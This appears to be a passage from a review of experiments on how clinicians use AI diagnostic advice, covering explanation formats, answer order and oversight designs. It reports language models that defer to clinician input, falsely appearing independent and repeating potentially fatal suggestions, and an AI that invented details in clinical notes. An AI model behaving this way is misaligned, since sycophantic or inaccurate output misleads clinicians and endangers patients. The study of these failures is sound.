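Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested such paragraphs on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). An image classifier made each prediction, and GPT-4V, an older model that can interpret images, then wrote the justification. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the language model usually cited something irregular about the mole to support the diagnosis.

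The laypeople had to tell melanomas from moles in 12 photographs, and the classifier got ten of them right. When it was right, its answer alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and adding a written explanation raised it by 13.4 in total. When it was wrong, the answer alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and the answer with an explanation lowered it by 21.1. The explanation made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell which it was. On these figures, answers with explanations lead to higher overall accuracy than answers alone if the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time.

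#### Physicians who seemed to resist

The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three diagnoses from a photograph with no history. Their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, and AI help raised that by about 21 percentage points. The AI's answer alone helped most and the written explanation least, though the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them.

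That conclusion is too strong, because doctors who are right 11.5 per cent of the time have little accuracy to lose. Even if they had copied every wrong answer, their score could have fallen only to zero. The study also counts participants as "deferential" if they were right only on cases the AI got right. Each physician saw two or three cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have about a 70 to 78 per cent chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and so could be counted as deferential.

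A more convincing benefit is that the explanations helped physicians know when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI, a level at which confidence is almost useless as a guide. A doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, though the experiment allowed neither.

#### Reasoning step by step

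The form of an explanation may matter more than its presence. In a 2026 experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others got GPT-4's output as a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a step-by-step argument from the findings to a diagnosis.

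| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists matching wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step argument produced a statistically significant gain. Spitzer and colleagues think the argument helped because radiologists could follow it and notice where it went wrong. But prompting the model for this argument also made its diagnoses slightly better, so this group received better advice as well as a fuller explanation.

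The researchers checked for this in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did best. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step group lost its advantage, scoring 94.0 per cent against 95.8 for the group with the list. The second check discards the cases on which the formats differed most, so it can't rule out a real benefit. But a hospital that saw only the 12-point gain could reasonably credit the style of explanation, when part of the gain may have come from a prompt that made the AI's answers more accurate.

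Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons, because the reasoning steps a model prints may not match the process that produced its answer, and they look so much like human thought that people may defer to the model as they would to an expert. This is a good objection to treating the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer, but a less persuasive one to using them as a checklist. If one step is that the patient's lungs are clear, a doctor can listen to the lungs, and what she hears will be relevant whether or not that step influenced the model's answer. But several true steps may make her trust a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

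#### Explanations that nobody opens

In one experiment, 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals decided whether patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. They had the patient data and a national guideline, and in some cases also recommendations from an AI and from software that applied the guideline. They could open explanations with one click, whereas many experiments put the explanation on the screen, where participants can hardly avoid it.

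The clinicians opened the AI's explanation only 9 per cent of the times it was available, and nearly half of them never opened one. When they did, it took up about a quarter of the time they spent on the case. They often kept their own decision when the AI's advice was wrong, so they could resist some wrong advice without reading the reasons for it. Overall, the advice still made them less willing to switch patients to tablets, though half of them disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. An explanation that works well in an experiment may therefore have very little effect on a ward if clinicians have to click a button to see it.

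### Warnings about the advice

A warning takes a busy doctor much less effort to use than an explanation does. Qazi's team tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their planted-error trial. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a green, amber or red light and based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

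The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But some of the gain could have come from physicians trusting good advice more when the light was green, and the overall average doesn't separate the two effects. The trial also can't show which cue worked, because everyone in the treatment group got both.

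Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the light gives them a second recommendation, from three other models, about whether to accept the first. The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians will use a second opinion when it takes only a moment to read, but the light's value depends on how often that opinion is right. The trial probably overstates how often it is, because the researchers planted mistakes in text that ChatGPT would otherwise have got right, and other models have a good chance of spotting such mistakes. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be harder for them to catch, because models that learned from similar material can share a misconception. In that case the light would be green, which would give the doctor more reason to accept the wrong answer.

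### Rival diagnoses

Another way to stop a single answer from dominating is to present a second one beside it. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) proposes treating the doctor as a judge who hears two cases. In one version, a single system presents two diagnoses with arguments for each. In the other, two systems each present their own diagnosis with supporting arguments. For the man with chest pain, one system would present arguments for a heart attack and the other for an embolism, and the doctor would decide between them.

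In their study, medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with an ordinary explained recommendation and then five with one of the judicial versions. The study measures accuracy, confidence, and whether participants feel that the decision was their own, that they were responsible for it, and that the system had steered them. The paper describes the plan but reports no results, because the team was still collecting data. Everyone uses the ordinary recommendation first, so any improvement in the second half could come from practice, and any decline from fatigue. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the order in later work.

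Showing doctors several possible diagnoses may not encourage them to consider alternatives. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses matched the AI's wrong first choice far more often than those who saw a single answer. In three of the seven cases where the list's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from thinking beyond it. The comparison is rough, since the formats were wrong about different cases and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided.

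The judicial design doesn't rank its two diagnoses, which avoids one weakness of the list but also hides useful information. If the software estimates that a heart attack is six times as likely as an embolism, two equally forceful arguments don't show the doctor that difference. And when neither diagnosis is right, she sees two persuasive arguments, both for wrong diagnoses.

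## Experiments on whether the clinician or the AI answers first

Some experiments keep the AI's output the same and change only whether clinicians see it before (AI-first) or after (clinician-first) giving their own answer.

### Why the order could matter

People can anchor on their own first answer as well as on advice they see first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) gives three well-documented reasons why people defend a first answer: sunk cost (reluctance to abandon something one has worked on), cognitive dissonance (discomfort at holding conflicting beliefs) and confirmation bias (looking for evidence that one is right). Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. The paper also cites research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though the reversal had improved the outcome.

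In the earlier model of joint accuracy, *s* was the clinician's chance of taking good advice when she is wrong, and *d* was her chance of taking bad advice when she is right. If the psychology is correct, both should be higher when the AI answers first than when the clinician does. Clinician-first order would then be better until the AI reaches some level of accuracy, and the practical question would be what that level is.

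### Early experiments with meals and X-rays of dogs

Clinicians used cognitive forcing, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", before AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried it on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

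When the AI was wrong, participants who faced one of these forcing steps chose the ingredient it suggested 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They also got more of those meals right, 27 per cent compared with 8 per cent, but still did worse than people with no AI, who got 49 per cent right.

Over all the meals, though, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. By a calculation from the averages, correct choices on those meals fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. The model predicts this trade-off, and with an AI that was right three-quarters of the time, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

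The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is evidence for making people pause, but not for having them answer first in particular. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps raised their rate of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2 to 11 per cent. Other people's rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could have been due to chance.

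#### Experts reading X-rays

Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars took part in Fogliato's experiment. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside any that it rated at 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded all their own findings for an image, then clicked to see the AI's output and could revise their answers.

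When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first readers marked it as present 71 per cent of the time and the clinician-first readers 65 per cent. The triangle itself seems to have influenced the AI-first readers, who marked 20 per cent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it. The clinician-first readers' rate also rose, from 25 to 40 per cent, so perhaps half of the AI-first readers' increase reflects real differences between the findings and the rest reflects the triangle. The order hardly mattered for findings that needed urgent care (67 and 65 per cent).

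The clinician-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with it. They said the output was useful for 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent for the AI-first readers. When they marked something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the AI-first readers. Answering first did not slow them down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

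To see which order was more accurate, the best place to look is the findings on which radiologists usually agree:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first readers correct | 96% | 62% |
| Clinician-first readers correct | 94% | 66% |

By these figures, AI-first order is better if the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time, but with so few readers this is only a rough guide. Across all findings, accuracy was 91 per cent for the AI-first readers and 90 per cent for the others. That measure is nearly useless here because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, so a reader who marked nothing would have scored 93 per cent.

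#### How firmly people hold to a first answer

The dermatologists in Küper's study and the trauma providers in Mastrianni's also seldom changed their first answers. But the clinicians who viewed eardrum images had answered first too, and they usually switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs, so answering first doesn't necessarily prevent people from changing their minds.

A more recent breast-imaging study looked for both kinds of error. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers saw the AI's advice before or after their own reading, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's grades by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. Explanations made readers less likely to follow wrong advice they saw first, and less likely to abandon a correct reading for wrong advice they saw afterwards.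 In Xu's experiment, written explanations had the opposite effect on laypeople.

Comparing those two error rates wouldn't show which order is safer, because some readers who agreed with wrong advice shown first would have made the same mistake alone. Reading twice, first without the AI and then with it, may also have a legal advantage. Bernstein, who studies how jurors judge radiologists, suggested it as a safeguard in a 2026 interview with AJMC.

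### Language models and written cases

Physicians can question and argue with a language model, which they can't do with a red triangle. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The earlier figures of 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 76 per cent for physicians using it come from this trial. Physicians without GPT-4 scored 74 per cent, so having it made no clear difference. Those with GPT-4 could consult it whenever and however they liked, so the trial didn't test any particular order.

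Several of the same researchers then tested whether a fixed procedure would work better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked on the same vignettes under the same scoring scheme. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customized only by writing instructions for it.

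The procedure followed the design with two independent opinions. The AI gave five diagnoses and seven next steps, then wrote a synthesis that compared its answers with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with the AI.

In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case, read the AI's analysis and then wrote their own answers. They could also ask for the synthesis. In the clinician-first group, physicians answered with ordinary resources and then pasted in the case and their answers. They read the AI's analysis and the synthesis, and had to either keep or revise their answers.

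| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinician-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with the AI than with ordinary resources, whether they or the AI answered first, and neither group's score differed significantly from that of the AI alone. The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90 per cent, which is a rounded median (89.5 per cent), but gives the physicians' scores as means. When means are used for both, the AI's lead over the AI-first group falls from five percentage points to two.

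No separate group used only ordinary resources. The 75 per cent is the clinician-first group's score before they saw the AI's output, so their gain of about seven points includes any improvement from a second look alone.

#### Whether the AI-first group did better

The overall difference between the two orders was 3 points in favour of AI-first, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 8. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't show that the two orders are equally good.

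The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These answers would most directly affect a patient's care, but they carry only four of the 19 marks for each case, so the gap is about a third of a mark. The order made no detectable difference to scores on the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which carries 12 marks.

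The 8.9-point difference warrants caution for several reasons. It was one of several secondary comparisons, and its interval comes close to zero. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people rather than individuals, which left 27 physicians in the AI-first group and 43 in the clinician-first group. In the clinician-first group, six physicians did not follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers, and the AI left out the synthesis in a tenth of cases. The synthesis was also automatic in one group and optional in the other, so the trial compared two slightly different procedures as well as two orders.

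The trial also couldn't test the main argument for having clinicians answer first, which is that it protects them from bad advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87 per cent by itself, well above the physicians. The model predicts an advantage for the AI-first order under those conditions. With an AI that failed more often, the result could have favoured the clinician-first order.

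#### Physicians who did change their minds

After seeing the AI's analysis, the clinician-first group improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases (36 per cent) and made them worse in 12 (8 per cent). In 61 cases they already had full marks, so they improved 52 of the 85 answers that could have scored higher. Eleven of the 12 answers that got worse lost only one mark.

These physicians were far more willing to revise than Fogliato's radiologists. Even the 14 who typed nothing beyond the required material changed some answers. The task may explain part of this, because someone writing a list can add a diagnosis without admitting that the others were wrong, while changing "absent" to "present" reverses the original answer. A written criticism of one's own answer may also be harder to ignore than the triangle the radiologists saw. The trial can't separate these explanations.

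Everett and colleagues think their procedure explains why they succeeded where free use of GPT-4 had failed. This is plausible, since the physicians' starting scores and the AI's own scores were similar in the two trials. But the trials took place a year apart, and the later group had more practice with chatbots. In that group, 39 per cent used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16 per cent of Goh's physicians. The procedure also ensured that the AI received the whole case, which Goh's physicians may not always have given it.

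A November 2026 study from Google, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues), also found that physicians were willing to revise their plans. Nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 scenarios, with one physician per scenario. As soon as physicians submitted a plan, they saw advice from Gemini 3 Flash and could keep the plan or change it.

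The share of plans that met the guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70 per cent. On a four-level scale, 25.5 per cent of the plans moved up and 3 per cent moved down. The gain was largest on specialist cases, where the share rose from 30 to 60 per cent. The physicians left 7.5 per cent of their plans for specialist cases unchanged, compared with 22 per cent for ordinary clinic cases. They seem to have relied most on the advice in areas less familiar to them, which is sensible as long as the AI is good at specialist cases.

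Every physician answered first, so the study can't compare the two orders, and no physician revised a plan without the AI's help. The scoring may also exaggerate the improvement. Another Gemini model graded the plans against detailed guideline criteria, which reward completeness. A doctor who leaves two tests for the next visit may lose marks for omitting them, and can regain those marks by copying the tests from the AI's longer list, even if they don't help the patient. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the scoring, and note that language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than doctors do, which raises costs.

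### When the AI anchors on the clinician

In Everett's clinician-first procedure, the researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. They noticed only when they read the transcripts that its analyses often looked suspiciously like those answers.

To check this, the researchers took 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the six vignettes. In the clinician-first group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases. In the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen any physician's answers, they compared its lists with answers from clinician-first physicians on the same vignettes. All three diagnoses matched in only 3 per cent of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52 per cent in the clinician-first group and 24 per cent in the AI-first group.

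The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be coincidence, and it has a straightforward explanation. A language model produces each word from everything already in the conversation, so the physician's answers can still influence what it writes even when it is told to ignore them.

This undermines the purpose of a second opinion. Suppose the doctor enters "heart attack" for the man with chest pain, and the AI lists heart attack first partly because she did. She sees two opinions that agree and becomes more confident, although only one is independent. The AI would also tend to be wrong about the same patients as she is.

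#### Helpful and misleading input

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) used simulations to study how clinician input affects AI recommendations. The researchers tested eight models on 61 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, running some models at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 21 versions. Each version worked on every case 20 times without clinician input, 20 times with helpful input and 20 times with misleading input. The helpful input listed the diagnoses and next steps that the journal's own experts had considered, including the right diagnosis. For the misleading input, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the experts' next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

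Helpful input made the models an average of 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis in their lists, while misleading input made them 5.4 points less likely to include it.

Most of the gain may be worthless to the clinician, because the right diagnosis was already on her list and the AI may simply have copied it. The loss occurs when she has missed the diagnosis and most needs the AI to supply it. GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, dropped the most, by 29.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-5's loss was smaller when it reasoned more.

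The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. Of those they rated potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent at least once in its 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11 per cent. Seeing the harmful suggestions barely increased Gemini's overlap with them, so it would probably have made most of them anyway.

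In a further test, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its final diagnosis. The results give each model its own versions of *s* and *d*:

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis when wrong | Switched to a plausible wrong one when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

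GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so its agreement was no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning was much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Giving reasons usually made a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, but it had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which abandoned a right diagnosis 43 per cent of the time when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and 74 per cent of the time when the clinician merely asserted it.

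The simulated input was short and tidy, and no real clinician read the models' replies, so the simulations can't show how often a doctor would be misled in turn. Newer models have also replaced those in the study. Because the models differed so much, a hospital has good reason to test the one it plans to use, with both correct and incorrect input.

### Having the AI answer before it sees the clinician's view

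The simplest remedy is to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" order for models that tend to agree with their users. Unlike in the AI-first order, the clinician can still make her diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. The software can store the model's reply and hide it until she has committed to her own diagnosis, much as the rebuilt ONCOCIN withheld its treatment plans. Everett's clinician-first group could have worked this way if the physicians had submitted the case and their answers separately.

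Lopez's team also tested remedies for when the AI has to see the clinician's view. One put a statement of doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", before the clinician's input. In GPT-5 without reasoning, misleading input had cut the rate at which the model listed the right diagnosis from 75.5 to 65.1 per cent. The statement of doubt reversed that drop, and the model still benefited from expert input. The remedy was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions, which GPT-5 continued to repeat.

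Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Averaged over all models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32 to 5 per cent, while keeping about 73 per cent of the helpful ones. The method costs more than a single run, and a doctor would still have to notice which useful steps were missing.

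Even when the doctor and the AI first answer separately, the AI can still anchor on the doctor's answer when it compares the two, and its synthesis may play down its own opinion in favour of hers. Showing her the AI's original answer beside the synthesis would at least let her see whether that had happened.

Hiding a clinician's opinion from the AI is also harder in a hospital than in an experiment, because a patient's record, unlike a vignette, contains other people's conclusions as well as findings. If the triage nurse has written "cardiac chest pain" and somebody has ordered a second troponin test, the record shows what the staff suspect before the doctor has entered anything. Software could remove the nurse's phrase, but the list of tests would still suggest a heart problem, and the AI needs that list.

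## Simulated consultations and interviews with clinicians

Researchers can simulate a consultation by hiring an actor to play the patient. Unlike a written case, the actor can express dread of another difficult birth or ask what else could be done. Simulated consultations and interviews are good at showing how clinicians react to a design and use it, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it improves decisions.

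### Six ways to bring an AI into the clinic

The widest comparison of designs comes from Shared CAIRE, a British project funded by the MPS Foundation, which supports research on the risks clinicians face. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, describe its six models:

| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Sees the patient as usual |
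| 2 | Recommends a treatment | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| 3 | Picks out useful facts and risk figures | Talks to the patient and decides |
| 4 | Gives both the information and a recommendation | Talks to the patient and decides |
| 5 | Talks to the patient and agrees a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
| 6 | Talks to the patient and passes on the conversation with a recommendation | Talks to the patient and decides |

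The team tested these models with 21 National Health Service clinicians, from trainees with two years in their specialty to consultants. Each clinician worked through three cases in about two hours, using a different model for each case. The researchers simulated the AI by writing its output in advance and putting it behind a button in a mock patient record.

Diabetes specialists had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and obstetric specialists whether to advise a caesarean. In each specialty, the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance in one case, contradicted it in another, and offered only one of several reasonable options in the third.

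The bad advice could be dangerous. The AI suggested a vaginal birth for a woman who had a vertical scar from an earlier delivery at 26 weeks. One participant, who saw only the recommendation, called the scar a well-established reason to avoid a vaginal birth. This participant disagreed with the AI but reported a lot of second-guessing.

### Why clinicians preferred information alone

The clinicians generally preferred Model 3, which gave information without a recommendation. They liked having risk figures to hand, such as the chance that the womb would tear during labour, because they knew the risks but not the exact numbers. Several expected this to save time in a busy clinic. They could also show the figures to the patient. Most didn't mention the AI to the actors at all, but mentions were most frequent with Model 3.

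The clinicians objected to recommendations partly because of what the AI had left out. In one obstetric case, a clinician complained that the recommendation did not account for the woman's traumatic last birth. Others disliked getting a yes-or-no answer to a question they thought was a matter of judgement, or wanted to check the reasoning against national guidelines, which would have taken extra time.

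The clinicians also worried about blame. All of them expected to be liable if the patient came to harm, whatever the AI had advised. Lawton and colleagues warn that this can lead to "algorithmic deference", in which a clinician follows advice she thinks is second-best, perhaps to protect herself. This differs from automation bias because she has already reached a different answer herself, so making her think harder would not help.

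#### Complaints about sound advice

Some of the evidence for these objections fits poorly with the conclusion the project drew from it. One diabetes clinician felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with changes to the patient's lifestyle. Another disagreed with the AI and lost confidence in the rest of the consultation. A third thought the case was much more complicated than the AI seemed to account for. All three were discussing the same patient, a lorry driver. Of the diabetes cases, his was the one the researchers had designed so that the right step was clear and the AI's advice was sound.

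By the study's own standard, the first clinician felt pressure to choose the right treatment. Clinicians can find a recommendation uncomfortable because it is wrong or because they are wrong, and the discomfort seems to feel much the same in both cases. Removing recommendations would spare clinicians this discomfort, but it would benefit patients only when the recommendation was wrong.

Clinicians can find information uncomfortable too. One felt guilty and exposed when disagreeing with the AI, in a consultation the white paper lists under Model 3. Risk figures that point firmly one way may feel like a verdict even when the screen doesn't state one. Another clinician, after consultations with Models 3 and 6, described feeling like "a vessel" for passing the AI's facts to the patient.

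#### How much the preference can show

Each clinician saw only three of the six models, so many never saw the favourite. One participant trusted the bare recommendation most because it contained the least information, but that person's other two consultations used Models 5 and 6. Models 3 and 4 differ only in whether they include a recommendation, so comparing them is the fairest test of whether clinicians want one. If the models had been assigned at random, about four of the 21 clinicians would have seen both. The white paper does not report how many clinicians preferred each model.

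It also doesn't show which model led to the best decisions. Twenty-seven outside clinicians read transcripts of the consultations and agreed with the outcome in 73 per cent of their reviews, but the published figure covers all six models together.

The project's main recommendation is that AI tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations until lawmakers revise product liability, the rules on when a manufacturer pays for harm from its product. Lawton and colleagues argue that, until then, clinicians risk taking blame that developers should share. They accept that recommender systems may have value later. Their argument therefore depends on who is liable for mistakes and what clinicians will tolerate, so a hospital could agree with it and still believe that recommendations make diagnoses more accurate.

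Clinicians' behaviour was clearest with Model 5, which was meant to avoid a consultation by letting them approve a decision that the AI and the patient had already reached. Every clinician called the patient in instead.

### An AI that takes the history and holds back its advice

Google tested a version of the same arrangement that physicians were much more willing to approve. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a system built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. It interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or suggest treatment.

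The interview has three stages. The system first takes a general history, then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises the patient's answers and lets the patient correct the summary. A second AI agent reads every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.

The system then writes a standard clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, a proposed diagnosis and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

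The system withholds its advice from the patient but gives the physician a finished diagnosis and plan before she has formed her own view. The design is therefore AI-first and recommendation-centric, although she has full authority over what the patient hears.

#### The comparison with clinicians

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with the AI, once with one of 20 primary care physicians early in their careers, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as the AI and write the same kind of note. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

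| | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Asked about listed warning signs | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| First diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Independent physicians also rated the AI's notes and the overall result more highly, and the actors preferred talking to it. Reviewing its work took physicians about 40 per cent less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

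The comparison favors the AI in one respect, because physicians learn to share their thinking as they question a patient, and here they had to withhold it, in writing and without training. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how well these clinicians do their ordinary jobs. No physician in the trial saw a patient in the usual way, so the trial can't show whether the AI with a reviewer is better than a doctor working normally.

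#### What the reviewing physicians added

The reviewing physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When they edited the human interviewers' notes, they improved 12 of the interviewing physicians' diagnoses and 10 of the other group's. Some of this difference would be expected even if the edits were no better than chance, because a better draft has less room to improve and more room to get worse. But the results also fit the earlier model of joint accuracy, in which a clinician's corrections help less as the AI gets better.

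The physicians did correct details that the AI had invented or misreported, ask for more urgent care and improve the follow-up plans, but a diagnosis score would not capture these changes. In one note, the AI had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer who read only the note would have had no reason to object, though the transcript was also available.

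It is hard to know how closely the reviewers checked. The AI's first diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, and reviewers declined to approve only four messages, so they approved at least seven despite a wrong first diagnosis. They may have edited some of these, and the right diagnosis was often further down the list. Independent physicians thought the reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43 per cent of cases.

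Reviewers in this trial approved nearly everything, whereas the Shared CAIRE clinicians approved nothing under Model 5. In Model 5, the AI had already agreed a decision with the patient, so a clinician who disagreed would have to undo it. Google's system had not agreed a plan with the patient, and its reviewers could rewrite the plan before anyone saw it. That may make sign-off more acceptable, but it doesn't show that the reviewers checked the plans carefully. Several reviewers said afterwards that they wanted easier ways to contact the patient themselves.

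### How intensive-care clinicians bargain with advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real hospital records. The patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs. For each patient, the clinician chose whether to change the intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

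For three of the four patients, the clinicians also had advice from a working model, trained on the records of 18,143 patients to choose the treatments that best predicted survival. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done. They couldn't score the clinicians' decisions as right or wrong, because nobody knows what would have happened to those patients under different treatment.

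The recordings showed four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took some parts and left or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | They took at least part of it every time |

One negotiator accepted the advice to start vasopressors, looked at the record again and added fluids. Another agreed with the general plan and used the AI's dose, which left one less decision to make. A third accepted the vasopressors in principle but would have tried fluids first and waited a couple of hours.

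Following only part of the AI's recommendation could be sensible, or it could lose the benefit. The model had estimated the value of particular combinations of fluids and vasopressors over a four-hour period, so a clinician who uses half of a combination is giving a treatment that the model didn't recommend. Counting only full acceptances would miss this. Clinicians chose exactly what the AI advised 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when they couldn't see its advice. Their agreement with the usual choice of senior doctors fell by more, from 63 to 50 per cent, and most of the departures didn't match the AI's advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the advice may have pushed some clinicians towards an option that matched neither the AI's advice nor the senior doctors' usual choice.

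#### Good and bad reasons for saying no

Some of the resistance came from flaws in the software. It sorted doses into five bands, and one band was 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water" on the patient. Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising her legs to see whether her circulation would respond to more fluid. The model had no access to that test, and the clinicians couldn't perform it during the study.

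Other reasons were less convincing. Eight clinicians expected the AI to repeat the standard guidelines, and some trusted it less when it suggested vasopressors before fluids. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence supports giving vasopressors early. Clinicians would find it easy to trust an AI that always agreed with standard practice, but it would have little to add.

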